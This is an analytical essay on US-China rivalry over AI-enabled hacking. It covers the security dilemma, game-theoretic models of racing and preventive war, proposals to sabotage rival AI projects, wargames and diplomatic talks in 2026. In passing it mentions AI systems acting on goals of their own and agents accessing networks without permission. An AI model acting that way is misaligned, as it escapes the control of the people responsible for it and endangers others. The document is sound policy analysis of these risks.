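A government that cannot see how far its rival's secret work has progressed may plan for the worst. Zhou's remark about a weapon that only others held expresses that fear, though he was also selling a product. If two governments think this way, the steps each takes for its own safety make the other less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a discussion among scholars, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. The dilemma is most dangerous when attacking seems easier than defending, as it did to many European generals in 1914.

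### Why a defensive intrusion looks like an attack

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to hacking. A government may break into a rival's networks in advance as a precaution, without expecting to use the access. A government that only wants to protect itself also has a reason to break in, because reading a rival's files is a good way to learn what its hackers will try next. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) that in the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to find out who they were and how they worked, and used what it learned to improve its own defenses.

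If the Chinese had discovered those intruders, they could not have told whether the Americans meant to watch or to sabotage. According to *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders in that position may decide that an attack is coming and escalate, or even try to pre-empt it. Or they may decide that the intruder is just keeping its options open. Their decision depends on how much they trust the other state, how important the network is, and how threatening they find intrusions in general.

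If peaceful and aggressive governments are equally likely to break in, then r is 1 in the formula for weighing signs of a secret lead, and finding an intruder should not change the victim's estimate of how likely an attack is. But the victim now knows that an attack would do more damage. Suppose the chance of an attack is 5 percent and the foothold raises the damage from 10 to 100. The expected damage rises from 0.5 to 5, so the victim has good reason to worry ten times as much, although it has learned nothing about its rival's intentions.

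As a Lawfare review of Buchanan's book pointed out, a state can watch conventional forces by satellite without entering anyone's territory. To get similar warning about hackers, it usually has to enter their networks.

Buchanan's argument explains why states keep breaking into each other's networks, but the worst outcome he feared has not happened. When American agencies found Volt Typhoon in their country's infrastructure, they responded with public warnings and repairs. Governments seem to have learned to tolerate much hostile access. They might be less tolerant if they thought the intruder could use all of it at once.

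### What AI adds

Defenders can sometimes find an intruder, but they have no comparable way to find out what a model is doing in a rival's data center. The same model can search a state's own software or its rival's for flaws, and switching between them requires different instructions and perhaps some customization. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses. An observer in Beijing could not have told these stages apart.

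Even purely defensive work can look threatening. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. An American would see the project as repairing software that everyone depends on, but a Chinese planner might see the United States protecting its own networks before a strike. The planner would be partly wrong, because Chinese customers of Apple and Microsoft receive the same fixes. But the planner could not check whether the companies or the NSA had kept any flaws secret.

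AI might also ease the dilemma. If agents become good enough at catching intruders and fixing flaws in a state's own networks, the state will have less need to break into its rivals' networks for warning of attacks. It would still want to know how good its rivals' models were, though, and rivals have strong reasons to hide that.

### When holding back makes sense

How much a government fears being left behind matters more to a race than how much it dislikes racing. Suppose two states each choose whether to race for a lead in offensive AI or to hold back. Let R be what a state gets if both hold back, P if both race, T if it races alone, and S if it holds back while the other races. If R is larger than T, holding back is the better choice only when the state's confidence that its rival will also hold back exceeds

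$$q^* = \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}$$

The table uses made-up values, with R at 4 and P at 2.

| Value of being left behind (S) | Value of racing alone (T) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 67% |
| −10 | 3 | 92% |
| −10 | 5 | No level is enough |

In the first row, a state can hold back if it is fairly sure its rival will too. The state in the second row expects a rival's lead to be disastrous, so it would need to be 92 percent confident that the rival will hold back. It could hardly be that confident when inspectors cannot count exploits. The state in the last row would rather lead alone than have both sides hold back, so it races whatever it expects the rival to do, even if the rival promises restraint.

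A government that believes a lead could be decisive moves down this table, because it would see such a lead as very dangerous in a rival's hands and very valuable in its own. This can happen even if the belief is false.

### What the United States has said and done

The clearest American example comes from unnamed sources. On June 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to passages quoted in The Canary (2026), Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide the work and customize models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the NSA could use the model to break into networks in China or Iran, but says it is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations. TechRepublic describes the agency as only exploring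 offensive uses, so it is also unclear how far the work had progressed. Senator Warner made his claim about Mythos and classified systems a week after the *Financial Times* report.

According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the reported reason for using Mythos was that America's adversaries would surely use such models too. This reasoning is close to a textbook security dilemma.

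Washington did not always act as though it were in a desperate race. The Pentagon had classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict military uses of its models, and the two were in a legal fight. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model in late June after the White House imposed limits. A government concerned mainly with staying ahead of China would have had a strong reason to settle the dispute with Anthropic first.

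In July the NSA restored an old name, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), to its elite hacking division, which builds tools to break into specific foreign networks and reportedly helped create Stuxnet. The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* gives several motives. The change partly undid a 2016 reorganization that had separated the people who write the tools from those who use them, and one former employee mentioned nostalgia for the unit's best years. Other former staff hoped that reuniting the two groups would help the agency get into difficult networks, especially as AI improved. In August the agency invited former members to a reunion and tried to persuade some to return, according to The Record's *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*. Grumaz (2026), in *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital*, expected the unit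 to receive a substantial budget increase from October 1.

A wider reorganization followed in September. Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026) reported that General Rudd was replacing the NSA's directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The NSA expected the centers to be fully working by January, and Matishak's sources said the aim was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. Kommersant's *АНБ планирует возродить разоблаченное Сноуденом хакерское подразделение* (2026) reported that a unit under both the NSA and Cyber Command would study how to use commercial AI models on classified networks. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has called the competition with China a race "that we absolutely must win", according to AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China* (2026).

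Army Cyber Command has gone further in public than the NSA. On October 12 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described a workforce of AI agents that would help run and defend the Army's networks and attack those of others. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the project began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as analyzing how to exploit a target, and has since mapped out a full defensive team of agents. Eubank said a human still checked all the agents' work, and that the command would let them do more alone as they proved reliable. At the same event Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that restraint would not protect anyone, because "bad actors might seek to do harm" whatever rules the Americans adopted.

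Some people outside government, including the former US official Chris McGuire, want the United States to have the largest lead possible. McGuire supports controls on chip exports as one way to keep it. If a lead could be decisive, it is clearly better for the United States to hold it than for China to. But the larger the lead Washington seeks, the harder it is for Beijing to believe that the purpose is defensive. The current lead has not reassured Michael McCaul, a Republican member of Congress, who told Defense One (2026) in July that China was three to five months behind and that this was "not very long".

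### What China has said and done

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published the most detailed official Chinese account so far of the dangers of AI. It appeared in the magazine of China's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen warned that some countries could now find vulnerabilities in bulk and link them into complete attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

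Chen was responding to what the models could do, as a state in a security dilemma would. According to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, he also drew on the American war with Iran to argue that the battlefield advantage had gone to the side with better technology, and that China must become self-reliant in key technologies, including advanced chips.

Chen's first concern, however, was the Communist Party's hold on power, not a cyberattack. His list of six risks began with threats to that power, such as fabricated videos and political rumors. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes his main themes as political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. The full text, which Cowhig (2026) translated into English, opens with long passages about using AI to develop the economy. Chen's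 ministry also gains influence if the party accepts that AI needs tighter supervision.

The article's timing suggests that it was also meant to influence negotiations. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington later that month, with talks on AI safety expected beforehand. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), thought the article drew a red line before those talks and showed that Beijing saw AI safety in terms of rivalry. A government preparing to bargain may describe a threat as larger than it believes it to be.

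Chen said nothing about China's own hacking. Martin reports that leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to help with them. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), from a minor technology news site, describes companies and elite universities building AI agents for defense and attack in response to Mythos. That would be a direct reaction to an American advance, but the claim needs better sources.

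In August a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the NSA of hacking the center that keeps China's official time and of pre-positioning for large-scale destruction. American agencies make nearly the same accusation against China over Volt Typhoon. When news of the NSA's China center broke, Global Times published a reading that was fairly restrained for a Chinese state newspaper. Its article *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026) quoted Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, who expected more American hacking of China but cautioned that the reorganization was not evidence that any particular attack had begun.

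China also revised its National Defense Mobilization Law, which governs how the country turns civilian resources to military use. Legislators approved the revision on August 28, and it took effect on October 1. A new provision calls for using advanced technologies and building up capabilities in emerging fields, according to AzerNEWS's *China overhauls defense mobilization law as security risks evolve*. Il Giornale's *Xi mette la Cina in modalità crisi* explains that the law does not list all the technologies it covers but provides for reserves of data, software and specialists as well as materials. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) suggests that Beijing could use the law to mobilize civilian AI companies, or ships for an invasion of Taiwan.

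China's draft revision of its defense mobilization law would help it put its AI companies to work in a war, but it is weak evidence of a reaction to American AI. China Daily's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026) gives the main official reason, which is that parts of the 2010 law no longer suited current needs. China had also been reorganizing its mobilization system since 2019, according to yam News' *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026). The draft reached the legislature in late April, only about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so officials must have started writing it well before the announcement.

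### What players did in exercises

In RAND's exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants act as the US president's most senior security advisers and recommend what the government should do. One exercise, Cyber Surprise, gave China a sudden advantage in AI for cyber operations. In the results, published in March 2026, most participants across six runs favored acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model, and building an American equivalent.

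These answers show how fear could feed a race. Building an equivalent would give China a reason to build something better. Acquiring the model would probably mean breaking into Chinese networks, and if the Chinese caught the intruders, they could not tell theft from sabotage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related RAND exercise in which participants who thought there was an advantage in being first called for more aggressive responses. This suggests that beliefs about the value of a lead matter, as they do in the table.

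But the Cyber Surprise scenario presented China's advantage as certain. Real advisers would spend much of the meeting arguing about whether the intelligence was right, and some would probably want to wait for more. The participants also played only the American side, so they did not have to face a Chinese response. And the six groups' results are not independent, because all six were given the same scenario and some feature of it could have pushed them the same way. Girven, writing about the series in 2025, called this area of policy "still largely speculative".

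The scenario may affect the answers as much as the method does. RAND and its partners used the same approach with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, but the threat in their scenario was criminals misusing AI, not a rival state. These officials stressed international cooperation, according to Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Europeans might have answered differently if the threat had come from China, and Americans might have been more cooperative if it had come from criminals, but nobody has run both scenarios with both groups.

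The CSIS exercise of July 21, in which members of Congress played the United States, tested something narrower. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were physical, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as cargo-scheduling software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. When the Americans guarded the main transport hubs, the AI agent playing China added attacks on logistics software and the companies that run it. When they spread their defenses, it attacked the data that planners use to forecast demand and assign cargo space.

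CSIS concluded that an AI agent could imitate Beijing well and that Congress should fund more such games, along with better defenses for local governments and ports. However, the rules favored the attacker, because it moved after seeing the American defenses. If each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all five. CSIS also trained its agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations, so the training data left out any operations that nobody detected.

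The American players mainly chose what to defend, so the game shows little about whether they would have raced. Playing it may still have made them more worried. Such exercises can spread fear among the people who set budgets, whether or not the scenario is likely.

### How much of this is a race?

In an arms race, each side does more because of what the other has done. Evidence of one would have to show that the NSA or the Chinese military did something it would not have done without the other side's progress. Most of the evidence does not show this. The United States was running hundreds of offensive cyber operations in 2011, and Volt Typhoon entered American networks long before Mythos existed. Two rivals that already hacked each other would probably have adopted AI agents anyway, for the same reason that banks and criminals did.

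The dates of the American steps also suggest this. The Army began building its agents in April 2026, the month in which the American company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the NSA started using Mythos soon after. Both steps followed advances at home, so the Army and the NSA seem to have been adopting a useful tool at least as much as they were responding to China. In January, before Mythos or the best Chinese models of 2026 came out, Rudd had already told senators that his first priority was speed.

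The Chinese company 360 was already announcing flaws found by its AI in April, so Mythos may have changed Zhou's advertising more than the company's work. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their best models. This helps them win customers and influence abroad, but it is a strange way to pursue a secret military lead because the NSA can also download the models. The Chinese government may have better models that it keeps secret, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

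Officials' statements are stronger evidence of fear than their programs are, but officials may tailor what they say to their audience. Kosiba was trying to build partnerships with industry and universities, and Chen was writing for party officials shortly before a summit. Both may have believed what they said. The reported reasoning at the NSA is better evidence because it came from people who were not speaking in public, though the *Financial Times*' sources may have had their own reasons to talk.

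Fear of a rival's lead might change how states use AI before it changes how much they build. In an Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, the adversary's AI repeatedly attacked American military networks in 2027, adapting to the defenses perhaps too fast for people to keep up. Pugh told reporters afterwards that the Army might accept more risk from AI in a conflict than in peacetime, Breaking Defense reported. By mid-October the Army had chosen two companies, from more than 100 submissions, to build agents that respond to intruders on their own within limits that people set. Those agents are for defense, but the same pressure applies to attack, because a commander who expects the rival's agents to act within minutes has less reason to wait for a person to check his own.

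## When would that fear lead to preventive action?

A government that fears a rival's future strength can try to stop the rival while it still can, instead of racing it. Preventive action uses force or sabotage to keep a rival from becoming stronger, whereas pre-emptive action responds to an attack that seems imminent. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two examples of preventive thinking from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

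Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. States have been more willing to act against weaker rivals. Stuxnet and the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 were both preventive, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a great power's AI program could bring the attacker far more harm.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that expect to fight should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because even if it means the promise now, nobody can hold it to its word once it is stronger.

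Fearon pointed out that a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept after the balance has shifted. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. If the shift is large enough, no concession the rising state can make now will compensate the declining state for what the rising state could later take from it.

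AI could produce such a shift. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance, because international pressure would no longer work once it dominated every rival. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the United States could write into the rules for its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor that lacks this rule. He doubts that Washington would constrain itself so tightly. China would also need to check that the models in use followed the published rules, which would be about as hard as checking that a state has no stockpile of exploits.

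### An illustrative model

A much simplified model, with made-up numbers, shows when the commitment problem leads to war. Two states are dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. The declining state puts a weight of d on the future and 1 − d on the present period. If it fights, it wins everything for good with probability p₁ now or p₂ later, and the war costs it c per period. It attacks now if

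$$p_1 - c > (1-d) + d\,\max(0,\;p_2 - c)$$

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the value of waiting. The best offer the rising state can make now is to give up the whole stake for the present period, which is worth 1 − d. Later it has no reason to offer more than its rival could get by fighting, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if the rival would do worse by fighting than by giving in.

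Suppose d is 0.9 and the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. It attacks only if c, the cost of fighting, is below 0.4. If c is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.2 and waiting only 0.1, even though the rising state has given up everything it can for now. Nuclear retaliation could easily push c above 0.4. A 5 percent chance of a nuclear response that did harm equal to ten times the value of the stake would alone add 0.5 to c.

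The declining state may also be unsure whether its rival's lead is real. If the lead is imaginary, let its chance of winning stay at 50 percent. Writing x for p₁ − c, the value of fighting now, it attacks only if its confidence that the lead is real exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{(1-d)(1-x)}{d\,x}$$

This version holds as long as c is at least as large as the 10 percent chance of winning against a real lead.

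| Cost of war (c) | Confidence needed to attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.4 or more | No level is enough |

If war would do little harm, weak evidence is enough to justify starting one. In the earlier example of an analyst looking for a secret lead, one sign raised the estimated probability of a lead from 5 to 17 percent, and two raised it to 46 percent. One sign would be just enough to justify an attack if the harm from war were 0.1, and two would justify it if the harm were 0.3, whether the signs were true or false.

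The formula also applies to a leader whose advantage is about to disappear. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 percent chance once its rival catches up. The leader is then the declining state, and it attacks at any cost below 0.8, twice the limit for the rival in the first example. A leader could therefore be more tempted to attack if it expects its lead to last only a few months than if it expects to keep it. The 90 percent is a generous assumption, though, because nobody has shown that a lead in hacking would win a war against a great power.

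The model leaves out a lot. It allows only all-out war or waiting, but most governments would probably try sabotage first. In the model, a war settles the matter permanently, although a real country could rebuild a bombed data center. It includes no allies or disagreements within a government, and the other side never strikes first. The rising state also cannot choose to slow down. If it could do so in a way its rival could verify, the reason for war would disappear.

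### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from secretly spoiling a model's training to bombing data centers. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from making such a bid. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

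If it worked, MAIM would get around the commitment problem, because a state that never gains overwhelming strength does not have to promise not to use it. Other states would have a reason to act whether or not they expected the leader to control its AI, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and a controlled one would endanger the leader's rivals. To keep sabotage from growing into war, states under the proposal would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

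The argument is about superintelligence and applies less well to a lead in hacking. If hacking alone leaves nuclear deterrence in place, a nuclear-armed rival risks less by waiting than it would if it faced a superintelligence that could overturn the nuclear balance.

Sabotage would also achieve less against hacking agents. It could delay the next model, but the saboteur would have to destroy every copy of the current model's weights to remove it. Since runs like those against Zero Energy need little compute, the leader could keep attacking networks with a small fraction of its chips. It would also keep any footholds it had already gained in its rival's networks.

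### Would China act?

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads the race to superintelligence. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does attack in this way, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works.

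The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The figures are one researcher's judgments. If each were ten points lower, the chance that MAIM works would fall to 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 39 percent.

Whether China would act depends heavily on how fast American AI improved. China might not notice a very sudden improvement until it was too late, and it would have no reason to attack if the improvement were slow enough that it could expect to keep up. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the decisive improvement took months or years. But he points out that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right laboratories and still misjudge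 what it saw.

The lags measured in 2026 are a reason to wait. A government whose companies are four to eight months behind can reasonably hope to catch up or to steal the leader's model, and either would be far less destructive than a war. Even with an equally good model, it might still be weaker because it has too few chips. China's leaders would also have to judge whether the United States would use its advantage. Delaney notes that even a state certain to win a confrontation might find its losses too great, especially if some of China's missiles had survived.

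Chinese officials and military researchers worry about American AI, but China's visible responses are more missiles and Chinese versions of the same tools, neither of which is preventive action. Volt Typhoon's footholds in American energy companies might let China cut the power to some data centers, but the American agencies that studied the group thought it was preparing for a crisis or war.

### Choosing the moment

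A state that relies on the threat of sabotage has to decide when to carry it out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats several objections he first raised with two RAND colleagues. They doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious threshold at which to attack. An AI program grows gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event. Delaney adds that the leading state could keep installing slightly more chips and training slightly larger models without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act.

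He replies that vague limits can still deter. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russian pilots would probably be bolder if they knew that nobody would shoot. A worried state could also begin with hacking and minor sabotage, which would show the leading state where the limit lay and leave time to negotiate.

That reply is weaker for cyber operations than for aircraft. States hack each other constantly, so the victim might mistake the warning for ordinary espionage or not recognize it as a warning. When Microsoft and large American banks had outages in November 2026, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had caused them. To send a clear message, a saboteur would have to admit responsibility, which would make it harder for the victim's government to ignore the attack.

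Mazarr and Delaney disagree about whether sabotage could work. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney says computing power is concentrated in few enough places to be a fairly easy target. Both may be right, because delaying the best new model might require attacks on only a few of the largest data centers, while ending a country's ability to run hacking agents would require attacks on nearly all of them.

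The threat of sabotage may encourage the race it is meant to prevent. If superintelligence would protect its owner from sabotage, a state close to building it has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Its rivals would have to watch for their last chance to act. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that misunderstandings become very likely. Most players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise already favored acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model.

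As Mazarr points out, mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by going first. Under MAIM, a state gains by acting before its rival is ready. This seems the most serious objection to MAIM, because a government that doubts its intelligence reports can safely wait if it can still retaliate later, but not if its only protection is to strike in time.

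### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative is based on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single advance lets one country dominate another. The two governments could then promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and could learn as much as possible about each other's progress. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their AI infrastructure and the rest of society harder to disable. Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

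The model gives some support to Mazarr's argument about gradual change. Suppose each period is a year and the cost of war is 0.1. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 10 percent in one year, it attacks. If the same fall takes seven years in equal steps, the rising state can always offer enough to prevent war. It has to give up about 91 percent of the stake in the first year and less in each later year. But a drop of more than about seven percentage points in any single year would bring back the danger of attack, so Mazarr's strategy depends heavily on his forecast. A doubling time of under five months in AISI's cyber tests makes a slow shift harder to count on, though it does not prove him wrong, since models may improve quickly without shifting military power much.

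Mazarr admits that promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. Resilience helps more because it does not require trust. With the cost set at 0.3 in the model, the declining state would no longer want to attack if stronger networks and a safer retaliatory capability kept its later chance of winning above about 41 percent. The rising state could get the same result by protecting itself well enough to cut its rival's present chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. A smaller change is enough here because it makes the attack itself less attractive.

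This advice conflicts with MAIM, under which AI projects have to stay vulnerable. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security, partly because better cyber defenses could leave bombing as the only way to stop a project. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden these laboratories. Hardening them seems better when the danger is a lead in hacking, since weak security also lets criminals steal the models. But it also makes the situation less stable, because a rival that can no longer steal a leader's model may fall further behind and become more afraid.

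Some dangers give both governments a reason to cooperate whichever strategy they prefer. Michael Chase and William Marcellino, also at RAND, examined in 2025 how the five problems in Mitre's testimony affect American and Chinese incentives to fight, compete or cooperate. Two of those problems are people without expertise using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that act on goals of their own. Neither government gains from a terrorist's virus or an uncontrolled AI agent, so they could work together against these dangers without giving up a lead. Cooperation on wonder weapons is much harder, because each government would have to give up something it hoped to have first without being sure that the other had done the same.

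### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and opened a new dialogue in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was part of that month's trade negotiations. According to UDN, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on September 25 and 26, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in their name for the technology. The White House text refers to AI in general as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

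Neither text defines an incident. The consultant Paul Triolo told the broadcaster VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that one likely case was an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

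A working communication channel between governments could stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if someone knew about the accident in time. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion in time. The channel would do less to reduce the fear that drives preventive action, because no government would use it to disclose a secret lead.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent set out broader aims on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared testing rules could prevent accidents, but a state planning a surprise attack would probably use a model it never released.

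Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. If both sides kept to the agreement, an AI agent would be less likely to start a war by itself, but a president could still order a preventive attack without breaking it.

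KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. He had previously resisted regulation because he thought it would help China. The two sides had planned the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, but even a productive round would not have affected most of the competition. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

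Chip controls, like preventive action, aim to keep a rival from becoming stronger, but they use no force. They may be much safer than sabotage, since China can respond with export controls of its own. They also give Beijing a reason to doubt American assurances. Chris McGuire, who supports such controls, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he said dialogue could still build some confidence.

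The two militaries have also kept talking. Officials discussed crisis communication for two days in Washington in early November, and others met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. On December 1 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said Washington insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region.

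Colby could not promise what a later administration would do with much better AI, even if he was sincere. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump had two years left in office. Such assurances can calm a crisis in 2026, but they do little to reassure a Chinese planner worried about the balance of power in 2030.
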